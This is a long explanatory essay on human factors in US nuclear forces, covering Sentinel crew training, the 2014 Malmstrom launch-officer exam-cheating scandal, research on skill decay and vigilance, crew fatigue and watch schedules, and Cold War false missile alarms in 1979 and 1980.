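The Air Force plans to replace Minuteman with a missile called Sentinel. In August 2026 it began work at Vandenberg on a training building of 160,000 square feet (about 15,000 square metres), according to Eurasia Review's *Sentinel ICBM Program Gains Momentum*. Operators and maintainers will practise there on simulators before they work on the real system. The government has also set up a joint Air Force and Army Corps of Engineers task force to support building new launch sites and launch control centres.

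The Air Force will have to run both the Minuteman and Sentinel missile systems for a time. Tolman (2026) reports in *New Sentinel missile system will bring major changes to F.E. Warren* that it has already begun dismantling parts of the Minuteman system. Lieutenant Colonel Luke Oman, who commands the 532nd Training Squadron, expects to teach the two systems in parallel. Minuteman operators will learn Sentinel first, then teach it to new crews.

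This plan uses the Air Force's existing experience, but Minuteman and Sentinel will both need the same people. A good Minuteman instructor who moves to Sentinel leaves a gap in the Minuteman classroom or on a crew. Minuteman instructors normally need 30 months as fully qualified crew members, and nobody can have that much experience on Sentinel before it enters service. If the Air Force keeps the same standard for Sentinel, the first instructors will need waivers or credit for their time on Minuteman.

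Checklist drill may also make the change harder, because officers who have practised one sequence until it is automatic may slip back into it on a different console, especially under pressure. New officers can avoid this by learning only one system, but the first instructors will have to write and test the new scripts while unlearning some of their own habits.

The number of new launch centres and the number of officers in each will determine how many students Vandenberg has to train in the long run. During the changeover, it will need enough instructors and simulators for both systems, even if Sentinel eventually requires fewer crews.

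## Regular tests and the 2014 cheating scandal

Certified missile officers take tests for as long as they hold the job, because people lose skills they do not use. In January 2014 the Air Force announced that officers at Malmstrom had been sharing answers to their monthly exams. In response, the Air Force changed how it trains and grades its launch crews.

### How fast skill fades

*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a meta-analysis, pools the results of 457 reports on people who learned a practical skill, stopped using it and later tried it again. Accuracy fell by about 0.08 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread around the average) for each month without practice, and speed by about 0.06. After a year without practice, an average performer's accuracy would be at about the 17th percentile of the group as it stood at the end of training.

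People lost half their gains in accuracy after about six and a half months, and half their gains in speed after about 13 months. A crew that is out of practice may therefore still work quickly but make more mistakes, which timing alone would not reveal.

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998), an earlier meta-analysis of 53 articles, found almost no loss of skill right after training and a loss of 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year. Skill declined more on mental tasks and tasks scored on accuracy than on physical tasks and tasks scored on speed. Decoding a message and comparing codes are mental tasks that demand accuracy, so those skills probably fade faster than the ability to turn a key on time.

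These averages come from many kinds of tasks, and missile crews rarely go half a year without practice. A crew that uses the simulator every month will not forget how to follow a checklist, but it may go a year without encountering a particular fault. Its skill at handling that fault can fade even though its training record is complete.

The evidence supports frequent practice more than frequent written exams. In *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, the dissertation behind the 2025 analysis, Tatel (2023) counts only performance of a task as a measure of skill, because someone who can recite the steps or recognise the right answer may still be unable to do the task. In one study Tatel cites, only 5 per cent of medical students could pass a practical first aid and life support assessment two years after qualifying in it.

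### Three exams a month

Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson, who then led Air Force Global Strike Command, described the testing routine in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Defense Department Press Briefing by Senior Air Force Officials* (2014). Missileers took three exams a month, each with about 30 questions, and also practised in the simulator. The pass mark was 90 per cent, or 27 out of 30.

Crews prepared with a study packet, a practice test and a classroom session, according to *Organizational Dysfunction in the US Air Force* (Fujii-Takamoto, 2016), an Air Force officer's thesis that draws on the official investigation. A separate support squadron ran the exams. Training and testing made no allowance for experience, so a new deputy faced the same demands as his commander.

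Officers formally qualified once a year through a full evaluation, and the monthly sessions were meant to keep their skills fresh in between. But commanders and crews came to treat every month as a new certification. Wilson said the simulator sessions had become evaluations too. This left crews with nowhere to make mistakes safely. If mistakes in every session count against an officer, he has good reason to hide that he is unsure of a procedure, and then no instructor will help him with it.

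Exam scores also affected careers, because missile duty gives supervisors few other ways to compare people. If a crew does everything right on an alert, nothing visible happens. Air Force Secretary Deborah Lee James said that in some cases scores had been the only difference between officers who were promoted and those who were not. The official pass mark was 90, but crews believed they needed 100. In NPR's *To Stop Cheating, Nuclear Officers Ditch The Grades*, a lieutenant at F.E. Warren said his superiors would treat him as "a D student" if he scored 90.

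In April 2013, the missile wing at Minot received a poor but passing grade for its crew operations and took 19 launch officers off duty, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cheating at Malmstrom* (2014). This gave crews another reason to doubt that a pass was enough. Most of the 19 retrained and returned within a few months. An officer at Minot wrote that the unit was suffering from "rot". PBS (2014) reports that, also in April 2013, a Pentagon advisory group led by retired general Larry Welch described the nuclear Air Force as "thoroughly professional, disciplined".

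### How often should anyone score 100?

Suppose an officer knows 95 per cent of the material, and each of the 30 questions tests a random piece of it. The officer's chance of a perfect score is 0.95³⁰, or about 21 per cent. The chances of exactly one, two and three mistakes are about 34, 26 and 13 per cent. Up to three mistakes still earn a pass, so the officer has about a 94 per cent chance of passing.

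The same officer would score perfectly on all three exams in a month only about once in 100 months. To get a perfect score on nine exams out of ten, he would have to know about 99.65 per cent of the material. Commanders should therefore have taken perfect scores month after month as a warning.

Such scores could have an innocent explanation, such as easy questions or a practice test very close to the real one. Commanders could have checked by adding a few questions that no study packet covered, or by comparing new deputies with experienced crew commanders. If the new deputies did just as well, either the exam was too easy or somebody was helping them, and in both cases the scores were useless for deciding whom to promote.

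The example also casts some doubt on the official account of why officers cheated. Wilson said that none of them needed the answers to pass, which may be true of most single exams. But an officer who passes 94 times in 100 and takes 36 exams a year should expect to fail about two, and a failure could keep him off alert and damage his career. Some officers may have cheated to avoid an occasional failure as well as to earn a perfect record.

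### The investigation at Malmstrom

Air Force criminal investigators discovered the cheating by accident when they found exam material on the phones of officers suspected of drug offences. On 15 January 2014, James announced that 34 of the roughly 190 launch officers at Malmstrom were implicated. Garamone reports in *34 ICBM launch officers implicated in cheating probe* that one officer had sent answers to 16 others, and that another 17 admitted under questioning that they had known about it. The Air Force took all 34 off missile duty and suspended their security clearances.

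By 30 January the number implicated had reached 92, almost half the launch officers at the base. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the Air Force suspected roughly 40 of them of cheating and thought the rest had probably known about it and kept quiet.

Investigators called the four junior officers at the centre of the scandal "the librarians" (Burns, 2014, *Four 'librarians' at core of nuclear cheating ring*). The four passed on answers to exams about emergency war orders, and one message included a photograph of a classified answer. Wilson said that three of them were also under investigation over illegal drugs, though Fujii-Takamoto mentions only one. The Air Force first dated the cheating to August and September 2013, but phone records later showed signs of it from November 2011 to November 2013.

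The Personnel Reliability Program required all these officers to report one another's lapses. Dozens of them knew about the cheating, but the Air Force learned of it only from the phones. James said things could have gone very differently if one person had spoken up.

The head of Strategic Command ordered every missileer to take a new exam by the end of 16 January. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *ICBM Force Retakes Nuclear Proficiency Exam* reports that 472 officers took it and 95.6 per cent passed. Twenty-one failed, and another 27 were on leave and had to take it later. The later tests explain why officials cited about 500 officers and 22 failures two weeks afterwards. Officials also gave the average score as 95.5 per cent. This and the pass rate could both be right, even though the average looks like a garbled version of the pass rate. A person who knows 95.5 per cent of the material would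 pass a 30-question exam about 95.6 per cent of the time.

A Pentagon spokesman noted that the pass rate was in line with historical averages. The rate is good evidence that most missileers could pass at short notice without help, but it is weak evidence about the effect of the cheating. The Air Force did not retest the officers it had already implicated, and dozens it implicated later may have taken the exam. Officers had also cheated mainly to score 100, so comparing the share of perfect scores before and after the discovery would have been more useful, but officials announced only the pass rate, the number of failures and an average score.

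On 27 March the wing commander, Colonel Robert Stanley, resigned, and the Air Force removed nine officers below him. They were the operations group's commander, deputy commander and head of evaluation, the commanders of all three missile squadrons, two squadron operations directors, and the commander of the support squadron that ran the exams. None had taken part in the cheating, but Wilson said they had failed to supervise their crews. The Air Force punished nobody above the wing, according to the Observer-Reporter.

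Crews from Minot and F.E. Warren filled in at Malmstrom, and most new graduates from Vandenberg went there as well. Wilson expected the wing to be back at full strength within three months.

### Why the numbers differ

Published accounts of the case give at least eight different totals for the number of officers involved. Most of these totals are consistent with each other because they cover different dates or different groups of officers.

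| Total | Date in 2014 | Officers included |
|---|---|---|
| 34 | 15 January | One sender, 16 recipients and 17 who knew |
| 92 | 30 January | All those implicated so far |
| 98 | February | 88 cases for the commander's investigation and ten that stayed with criminal investigators |
| 79 | 26 February | Cases that the investigation upheld out of those 88; it dismissed the other nine |
| 100 | 27 March | 82 upheld, nine dismissed and nine still with criminal investigators |

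The final breakdown, from Stars and Stripes' *9 nuclear missile wing leaders fired; commander resigns*, explains why the number 91 appears with two meanings. Wilson used it for the cases commanders handled (82 upheld and nine dismissed), while some press reports used it for everyone the Air Force had not cleared (82 upheld and nine still open). Fujii-Takamoto's total of 89 is apparently the 79 upheld cases plus the ten the criminal investigators had kept.

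The January estimate that fewer than half had cheated proved too low. Breaking Defense's *Malmstrom Commander Resigns; Two Senior Officers, 7 Others Fired* divides the 79 upheld cases by what each officer did. Sixty-seven had received answers, though this does not prove that they used them. Four had only sent answers, and three had asked for them without success. Only five had known about the cheating and failed to report it without taking part themselves.

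### A few officers or the whole system?

Wilson told reporters that the cheating would probably never have happened without the four officers at its centre. Their role helps explain how the answers spread so widely, but not why dozens of colleagues accepted them or why nobody reported the cheating.

The investigators' survey of missile officers suggests the problem was older and more widespread. About 60 per cent agreed to some extent that squadron leaders knew of improper behaviour. Three-quarters of the accused were lieutenants, and Tony Carr, a retired Air Force officer, told the Observer-Reporter that they had probably adopted existing standards.

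The Air Force said it found no cheating at the other two missile bases. It had evidence from phones at Malmstrom, but at the other bases it interviewed leaders and groups of crew members, and asked every missileer to declare any knowledge of shared exam material. This relied on crew members to report cheating, as they were required to do, but at Malmstrom they had failed to do so for up to two years. Former officers told NPR that there had been cheating at F.E. Warren too, although their accounts do not show how common it was.

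The investigation blamed a culture in which senior leaders demanded perfection. Fujii-Takamoto's summary describes several ways the exams encouraged cheating. Missileers work in pairs and must correct each other, but they took the exams alone. Crew commanders felt responsible for their deputies and helped them. Leaders never clearly explained what kind of help counted as cheating. They also stayed out of the classrooms because they thought they would be disruptive, although they interfered in much smaller matters in the missile field.

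Fujii-Takamoto considers this diagnosis too narrow and blames decades of neglect after the Cold War. The Air Force passed the missiles from one command to another and cut its staff. Officers typically left the missile force after four years and returned as squadron leaders 10 to 14 years later, so few mid-ranking officers were around to guide lieutenants, who became loyal mainly to each other. In *A year later*, Lowther (2015), who served on the investigation team, also stresses the shortage of people and money. The exaggerated value of a perfect score explains why officers broke the rules on exams in particular. Neglect does not explain that, though it convincingly explains low morale and weak supervision.

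While the Malmstrom investigation was under way, Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel learned of cheating by instructors at a Navy nuclear propulsion school in Charleston, South Carolina, where sailors learn to run the reactors that power submarines and aircraft carriers. The instructors worked with reactors rather than weapons, and the Navy had not moved its reactor program between commands as the Air Force had moved its missiles. Neglect of the missile force therefore cannot explain all cheating on nuclear exams. Cheating by instructors may also do more lasting harm than cheating by operators, because students learn from instructors what the service will tolerate.

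### What the Air Force changed

Five reviews in 2014 produced almost 1,000 pages on the missile force. Lowther lists them as the investigation, a study of crew training, an internal and an external review for Hagel, and the Force Improvement Program, in which junior airmen interviewed their colleagues and proposed changes. The program's team spoke to 835 people and made more than 300 recommendations. Lowther points out that many of the same recommendations had appeared in earlier reports.

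The Air Force changed the grading almost immediately. Exams became pass or fail, and supervisors no longer recorded scores. An officer with 28 correct answers, enough to pass, now had nothing to gain from getting two more. But an officer who expected to get 26 and fail still had as much incentive to cheat, and the change hid the difference between a bare pass and a perfect score.

Lowther writes that by early 2015 the missile wings had replaced the monthly exams with an extra simulator session each month, in which crews could make mistakes without losing their place on duty. Simulator sessions fit the evidence on skill decay much better than exams do, because crews practise the task instead of answering questions about it. The wings also moved instructors back into the missile squadrons and began making crew commanders responsible for training their deputies. Under a new career pattern, missileers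 were to spend three years on alert and then three as instructors or evaluators, so that crews would learn from more experienced people.

Wilson wanted to borrow other methods from aviation. Aircrews memorise a short list of emergency steps and take a monthly test on it. They also take a quarterly exam on questions about their aircraft that they receive in advance. Nobody gains much by leaking questions that everyone already has, but people may memorise answers they do not understand. About every 17 months, aircrews also have a full evaluation with written exams, a simulated emergency and a real flight. Wilson planned a similar cycle for missileers, with evaluators watching crews at work in the missile field.

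The Air Force also considered testing crews as teams. Lieutenant Colonel Barry Little, who ran training at F.E. Warren, told NPR that a team had to make the right decisions but individuals did not have to be perfect. He said simulator performance and an officer's reputation among his peers would count for more in promotions. These changes bring the assessment closer to the job, but officers still compete for the same posts. If commanders rank them on simulator grades, crews will again have a reason to hide their weaknesses in training.

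### Did the changes last?

Lowther returned to the three missile bases after a year and interviewed more than 50 people. By then, the Air Force had carried out or started work on 98 per cent of the Force Improvement Program's recommendations. The speed of change surprised him, though as a member of the investigation team he was not neutral. Some experienced missileers feared that later commanders would move the money and people elsewhere.

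The Air Force appears to have kept the extra simulator practice, as it raised the quarterly minimum in December 2025. The current 18-month limit on evaluations is also close to the cycle Wilson proposed, though written exams remain.

It is harder to tell whether attitudes changed. GAO reported in 2021 that the Department of Defense was still working through 247 actions drawn from the 175 recommendations of the two 2014 reviews for Hagel and a related Strategic Command memorandum. GAO looked closely at nuclear weapons guards rather than launch crews. It found that the department was relying on morale surveys with missing data, errors and low response rates, which could not show whether the changes had worked. The department set up a group in 2014 to monitor these problems, then replaced it in 2021 and again in 2022. GAO warned in 2024 that such changes put continuity at risk.

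The latest review, GAO's *ICBM Modernization* (2025), found gaps in guard training and staffing as the Air Force prepares for Sentinel. There is still little independent evidence about the exams that launch crews take now. No cheating case of similar size in the missile force has become public since 2014, but the Malmstrom ring lasted up to two years and came to light only through an unrelated drug inquiry. The Air Force could look for cheating directly by giving a random sample of crews an exam with new questions and comparing the results with their usual scores. A large drop would show either that officers were sharing answers or that they had memorised the questions without learning the material.

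## Fatigue and attention on watch

An officer who passes every exam can still miss a signal on shift. In laboratory tests, people watching for rare signals begin to miss more of them after about half an hour. Short sleep makes people slower and less reliable, and the effect builds up over days. A break can restore attention quickly, but recovering from a run of short nights takes several days.

### The clock test

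During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force noticed that its radar operators became less efficient as a shift went on. In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began to study why they were missing German submarines, according to the review *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. *Performance-linked visual feedback slows response times during a sustained attention task* describes his laboratory task, which was deliberately dull. For two hours, volunteers watched a pointer move around a blank clock face in short, equal steps and had to respond whenever it jumped twice the usual distance. After 30 minutes they were missing more of the jumps.

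*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the 75 years of research that followed. Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour rest or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to pay attention made no difference.

The size of the decline depends on the task. See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions in 1995 and compared how well people could tell signals from background at the start and end of a session. The average loss, divided by the random variation in scores, was 0.71, which is a fairly large effect. An earlier review of work from the 1970s found no such loss in many experiments and a loss of around 20 per cent in the rest.

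Rare signals are harder to catch than common ones. In 1969 Baddeley and Colquhoun showed people a row of six disks every two seconds and asked them to report any row with one slightly larger disk. The share of such rows varied from 2 to 36 per cent. When larger disks were common, people found more of them but also raised more false alarms. An analysis of 30 other studies suggests this happens because people start a session expecting more signals than they get, then report less and less often until their reports roughly match the true rate. By that logic, someone watching for an attack that never comes would drift towards reporting nothing. Missile-warning staff have some protection because satellites also detect test launches and space rockets, which give them signals to report.

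### Boredom or exhaustion

Psychologists disagree about why detection falls. Some think that watching exhausts a limited mental resource. Others think the task is too dull to hold attention, so the mind wanders. See and colleagues' results offer some support for both explanations. In two of the four kinds of task they compared, people lost more sensitivity when events came faster, as expected if the work exhausted them. In the other two, a faster pace slightly reduced the loss.

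A watcher may miss a signal because they have become worse at telling signals from background, now want stronger evidence before reporting anything, or were not looking. Findings conflicted as early as 1963, when Broadbent and Gregory found that watchers grew more cautious, while J. Mackworth and Taylor found that they grew less able to see the signal.

Thomson and colleagues argue that many apparent losses of sensitivity are changes in caution. Suppose a signal produces evidence that averages four standard deviations above the background average, and a watcher reports anything above three. He catches 84 per cent of signals and raises a false alarm on about one background event in 740. If he later raises his threshold to four, he catches only half the signals. In a session with 500 background events, his false alarms would fall from perhaps one to none. An experimenter would see many more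 misses but almost no change in false alarms, and might wrongly conclude that the watcher's eyesight or concentration had failed.

To test this, Thomson and colleagues asked people to pick out words for four-legged animals and gave one group tempting wrong answers, such as words for animals without four legs. When the researchers compared only the targets and the tempting words, people had become more cautious but no less able to tell the two apart. Klein and Feltmate accept that this can happen, but agree with critics that the paper leaves out much of the earlier evidence.

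Recent experiments have reproduced the decline, though it can be small. Feltmate and colleagues had each participant complete four full runs of a modern attention test. On an index where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, sensitivity fell from 0.905 to 0.886 over a run, and Luna and colleagues found a similar drop. However, this index can also fall when people become more cautious. Researchers who reanalysed a larger set of results from the same test, using a method that separates out lapses of attention, found evidence of lapses instead of a loss of sensitivity. Boredom or fatigue could cause lapses, so this does not settle the argument.

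Klein and Feltmate conclude that no single theory will explain every case. The choice between theories matters most when planners decide whether to give the watcher more to do. Extra tasks might keep a bored watcher alert but would make an exhausted one worse, while a rest should help both.

### A day underground

*Identifying Key Workplace Stressors Affecting Twentieth Air Force* (Hardison, Rhodes and colleagues, 2014) describes the schedule of American missile crews in early 2013. The report comes from RAND, a research organisation that works for the Air Force. Officers worked in pairs on 24-hour shifts, called alerts, in a sealed launch centre, usually eight times a month. Before each alert they attended planning sessions and briefings, then drove for between 30 minutes and three hours, or longer in bad weather. Including these duties, the drive back and paperwork, each alert took about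 32 hours. Eight alerts took 256 hours a month, including time asleep in the launch centre, compared with about 173 hours in a month of 40-hour weeks. Officers had about 12 hours of compulsory rest after each alert and fitted classes, tests and simulator sessions into the remaining days.

The launch centre had one bunk, and only one officer could sleep at a time. Many tasks required both to be awake, so an alarm or an exercise could wake the sleeper at any hour. These interruptions made an alert very different from the clock test. They probably helped the officer on watch to stay attentive, but they disrupted the other officer's sleep. A commander training a new deputy often stayed up to watch him, which left the more experienced officer more tired.

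### The 18-hour day at sea

American submariners used to work an 18-hour cycle of six hours on watch and 12 off. The U.S. Navy's *Force Operational Notes Newsletter* traces it to the start of the nuclear submarine era, when longer handovers and more off-watch duties made the older pattern of four hours on and eight off hard to keep. Each sleep started six hours earlier by the clock than the last, but the human body keeps to a day of about 24 hours. A captain compared the effect to flying six time zones east with each watch. Training and repairs also cut into the one long sleep that the 12 hours off seemed to allow. The review *Circadian misalignment on submarines and other non-24-h environments* cites a study of a ten-week patrol in which the normal daily rhythm of the crew's mood disappeared.

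The Navy has since moved submariners to a 24-hour day, usually with eight hours on watch and 16 off. Sources date the change from 2012 to 2015, probably because they describe different steps. *Submariners On New 24-Hour Watch Schedule* (Bergman, 2015) says the Navy decided to allow 24-hour schedules in 2012, tried eight-hour watches on USS Scranton in 2013–14 and began moving the whole force over in spring 2015. The Navy's newsletter says eight-hour watches were authorised in May 2013. Navy Times' *This life changing shift has made submariners much happier* says the transition began in 2014.

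British submariners work six hours on and six off, according to the Royal Navy's *Silent night for the silent service* (2025). Unlike the American 18-hour cycle, this pattern repeats at the same times every day, but it splits sleep in two. Forces News' *Record-breakers* reports a British deterrent patrol of 205 days. An opinion piece for Forces News estimates that crews on such patrols go six months without sleeping more than about four hours at a stretch.

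Isolation alone need not disrupt sleep. The French study *Sleeping under the Ocean* (Trousselard, Leger and colleagues, 2015) found that nuclear submariners kept their sleep and wake patterns throughout a mission.

Warning centres also need people on duty all night, whose work is closer to the clock test than a launch crew's is. The drive home is a further danger for night staff on land. In a study that Hardison and colleagues cite, 23 per cent of people commuting after a night shift said they had fallen asleep at the wheel, compared with 13 per cent of daytime commuters.

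### Burnout in the missile force

The RAND researchers mainly wanted to find out why people in the missile force were unhappy. They had 90 days, from December 2012 to February 2013. They held 30 focus groups at the three missile bases with 112 service members and 15 spouses, and gave them short questionnaires. These included an established ten-item burnout scale from 1 to 7, on which an average of 4 or more indicates burnout.

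Missile officers, junior guards and the cooks who work in the missile fields all averaged 4.4. The officers rated the stress of their job at 5.8 out of 7, higher than any other group did. They were also the most likely to say that they got too little sleep in the field and slept badly on their days off. On average they leaned towards agreeing that they were often bored at work and also that they were often overwhelmed, so the job may be both boring and exhausting.

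Stress did not always come with burnout. Junior officers in the security forces rated their jobs as stressful (4.7) but scored only 2.7 for burnout and, unlike the missile officers, mostly enjoyed the work.

Only 13 missile officers took part, all volunteers. At F.E. Warren, the invitations went out the day before the first groups met. Unhappy officers may have been more eager to come, and the busiest may have had no time, so the average could be too high or too low. The researchers also did not measure how well the officers did their jobs. The results are a good reason to study crew fatigue further, but they cannot show how common burnout was or how many signals tired crews missed.

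The Associated Press' *Study* (2013), which was based on a draft, made the findings public. It reported that court-martial rates in the missile force in 2011 and 2012 were more than twice those of the Air Force as a whole. Hardison and colleagues warn that differences in the force's make-up or stricter enforcement could explain some of the gap in misconduct.

RAND recommended a larger survey, repeated regularly. By the time its report came out, the Air Force had interviewed or surveyed nearly 3,000 people in the missile force as part of its 2014 reviews. GAO later criticized the nuclear force's morale surveys, which suggests that regular, reliable tracking has been harder to achieve.

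### Shorter watches, breaks and rotation

The evidence that shorter watches reduce the effects of fatigue is mixed. *Changes in higher order cognitive function between four watch keeping schedules* compared four patterns in a laboratory, each with 6.5 hours a day in bed. People on four-hour watches who slept at night did best on tests of memory, learning and mental flexibility, and people on six-hour watches who slept in two daytime periods did worst. However, people on four-hour watches who slept in the evening did almost as badly, and worse than a group with some eight-hour watches. The timing of sleep seems to have mattered at least as much as the length of the watch.

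Shorter watches also have greater drawbacks for some crews than for others. According to KSL's *Navy OKs changes for submariners' sleep schedules*, submarine crews are too small for more than three rotations, so each sailor has to stand watch for an average of eight hours a day, however the Navy divides the time. With 12-hour alerts, missile crews would have to drive out twice as often. Preparation and travel, which took up about eight of the 32 hours in the 2013 schedule, would take up about eight of 20.

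Breaks within a watch require fewer resources. In an early experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced both missed signals and the slowing of responses. The crew of USS Providence at first took a break halfway through each eight-hour watch, but later let individuals choose when to stop. Their captain, Commander Tony Grayson, told Bergman that this kept people more alert, and that it was better not to relieve the whole team at once. However, the U.S. Navy warns that people who are short of sleep for days often think they are performing well. Crew members who choose their own breaks may therefore not ask for one when they need it. Each extra handover also brings some risk.

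Rotating people between day and night watches shares out the worst hours but gives everyone a form of jet lag. The Navy advises crews to stay on a new routine for at least three weeks and to shift sleep later rather than earlier. Providence avoided the problem by keeping each person on the same hours for the whole deployment.

### Protected sleep

The Navy's newsletter recommends about eight hours of sleep at the same time each day. Supervisors have to stop waking people for routine reports and may have to give up some training, which the newsletter argues is worth little anyway because exhausted people do not retain it. Cooks have to plan meals differently, since a sailor on fixed watches could otherwise spend weeks eating dinner for breakfast.

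Grayson reported that his crew slept better, exercised more and performed better. Five junior officers on a panel that Navy Times covered also praised the new schedule, and one mentioned alertness in particular. These accounts are encouraging, but they come from people who liked the change, and deployments also differ in other ways. The Navy's newsletter shows the benefit in graphs, but these come from a computer model that predicts performance from sleep, not from measurements of crews' actual performance.

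The Navy says that for the first few days of a 24-hour schedule, the midnight watch is riskier than it would be on the 18-hour cycle, because those sailors have not yet adjusted to sleeping by day. A captain might reasonably keep the 18-hour cycle for a short trip.

### Practice signals

Supervisors could add practice signals to a quiet watch so that the watcher has something to find. The disk experiment suggests that this would increase both detections and false alarms. More false alarms may be acceptable in baggage screening, but at a nuclear warning centre, a false alarm could bring senior commanders into an emergency conference.

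Telling people afterwards whether they caught the practice signal might help too, as feedback did in Mackworth's work. But in a newer experiment, feedback slowed people's responses.

A practice signal only helps if it looks real, but a realistic fake warning on a live screen is dangerous. Warning staff could practise on a separate screen, as launch crews do in their simulators, but they would know which signals were fake and might be no more alert to the real ones.

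### The limits of a second watcher

If two watchers each miss 20 per cent of signals, and their misses are unrelated, only 4 per cent of signals will be missed by both (0.2 × 0.2).

Two people on the same shift tend to get tired together. Suppose each misses 5 per cent of signals during the half of the watch when both are fresh, and 35 per cent during the half when both are tired. Each misses 20 per cent on average, but the chance that both miss a given signal is 6.25 per cent, compared with 4 per cent if each missed 20 per cent throughout. Almost all the joint misses happen in the tired half. In general, if the two are always equally tired, the chance of a joint miss is the square of the average miss rate plus the variance of that rate over the watch.

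Deference can do more damage. If the second watcher assumes half the time that nothing is wrong because the first has said nothing, the pair will miss 12 per cent of signals, three times as many as two independent watchers. A new missile deputy has an obvious reason to defer to a more experienced commander. The missile officers in the RAND study also agreed more strongly than any other group that it would be bad to tell a supervisor what bothered them about the job. Officers who feel that way may also hesitate to challenge a senior partner, though the question was not about correcting a partner.

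For much of a missile alert, only one officer is watching because the other is asleep. The two-person rule still prevents the officer on watch from carrying out a critical step alone, but it does not help him notice a fault. If he wakes his partner, she may be groggy, which the Navy says can happen after naps of 30 minutes to two hours.

Commanders could stagger shifts so that one of the two people on watch is always fresher. This is fairly easy at a warning centre, but in the missile fields it would mean an extra drive for every change of officer. A simpler measure would be to have each person write down what they think a signal means before the two discuss it. That would reduce deference, but it wouldn't help if both were too tired to notice the signal.

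## Judging a warning or an order

Once someone on watch has noticed a possible attack, the duty officers have a few minutes to judge whether it is real. Almost all their alarms are false, and four false alarms from the Cold War are documented in enough detail to show how people responded. If a warning leads to a launch order, the crews who receive it have the narrower task of checking who sent it, not whether it makes sense.

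### From alarm to confidence level

When a sensor detected a launch during the Cold War, the data went automatically to NORAD's command post inside Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado. According to *Defensive Watch* in Air & Space Forces Magazine, the officer in charge then called the sensor sites while the Pentagon's command centre started a conference call. The officer then quickly told everyone on the line whether the missile threatened North America.

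The calls to the sites help rule out a fault or a test. The officer also looks for confirmation from a second type of sensor. Hart and Goldwater (1980) write in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that coastal radars should pick up submarine missiles within minutes of the satellites detecting them, and northern radars should pick up land-based missiles several minutes after that. If a radar detects nothing, that is evidence against an attack only once the missiles should have come into its view.

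Context can also help people judge a warning. In October 1960 a radar in Greenland indicated a Soviet missile attack with 99.9 per cent certainty, according to the Russian-language news outlet RTVI's summary of an article by the political scientist Nathan Orlando. The radar had picked up echoes from the moon rising over Norway. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York at the time, which made an attack on the United States less plausible.

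The officer then reports a level of confidence. NORAD gave two ratings. "System confidence" apparently concerned whether the warning equipment was working properly, and "NORAD confidence" whether an attack was under way. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *False Events* describes a test in March 1980 in which a new radar site's equipment registered a simulated target as real. NORAD opened a conference about a minute after the simulation began and gave both ratings. With a single rating, commanders might confuse a working system that detects nothing with a broken one.

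The officers could hold three levels of conference. The lowest is a missile display conference. In 1979 they held 1,544 routine ones and another 78 about possible threats to North America. Satellites have to be sensitive enough to catch every launch, so they also respond to other sources of heat. The next level, a threat assessment conference, brings in senior officers and starts measures to protect the forces. Hart and Goldwater count four of these between January 1979 and June 1980. One followed a Soviet submarine exercise in which a missile's projected path seemed to reach North America. As of October 1980, nobody had convened the highest level, a missile attack conference, which includes the president.

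### November 1979: a simulated attack on live screens

On 9 November 1979, staff at Cheyenne Mountain were testing new warning software. The U.S. Space Force says the test used hundreds of artificial launch messages to simulate a third world war on an offline backup system. Some of the test data reached the live displays, and NORAD's screens showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles approaching.

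NORAD's computer was sending the same false data to more than one command post. Wright (2015) points out in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that the apparent attack therefore did not look like a local glitch. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference.

Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), a White House file, includes Defense Secretary Harold Brown's report to President Jimmy Carter. Within a minute, officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles, saw that the data did not fit a real attack. They could compare NORAD's display with data directly from some of the sensors. The satellites were working normally and showed no launches, and the radars had detected no submarine missiles. Brown wrote that the officers conclusively judged the attack false in less than six minutes. *November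 9, 1979*, an Air Force history page, gives eight minutes, possibly because it counts up to NORAD's formal assessment.

The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that ten fighters and the president's airborne command post had already taken off, the command post without the president. Kimball (2019) writes that American bomber and missile forces also went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that no nuclear force had raised its alert level. Brown had a reason to play down the incident, but his report is the more direct source.

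Brown banned anyone from connecting the test computer to the main system without first warning everyone concerned. NORAD then moved software testing to a separate site, which cost $16 million according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981). NORAD officials had asked for a separate test computer before the incident, but the request failed for lack of funds. Investigators could never reproduce the exact failure.

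### June 1980: a faulty chip

The next false alarms came from the equipment that sent NORAD's results to other command posts. On 28 May 1980, Strategic Air Command's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and a display at the Pentagon's alternate command centre briefly showed 9,000. Nobody raised an alert. The fault returned at about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June and lasted much longer. The times below come from *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown's Department of Defense memorandum to Carter.

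| Time from first false display | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 minutes | Strategic Air Command's display shows two missiles, then 200 |
| Under 2 minutes | Strategic Air Command sends bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| 6 minutes | Its display shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 12 minutes | The Pentagon's display begins to show 200 missiles, and its duty officer soon calls a missile display conference |
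| Soon afterwards | A display shows 220 land-based missiles that have already hit, and the officer calls a threat assessment conference |
| 32 minutes | The threat assessment conference ends |
| 33 minutes | Strategic Air Command ends its alert |

Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts decided within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and different posts were seeing different attacks. NORAD's own screen never showed the false data. A fault is harder to spot when it gives everyone the same plausible picture than when it produces random numbers. In 1979, the false attack was more consistent, and the posts did not see different versions of it.

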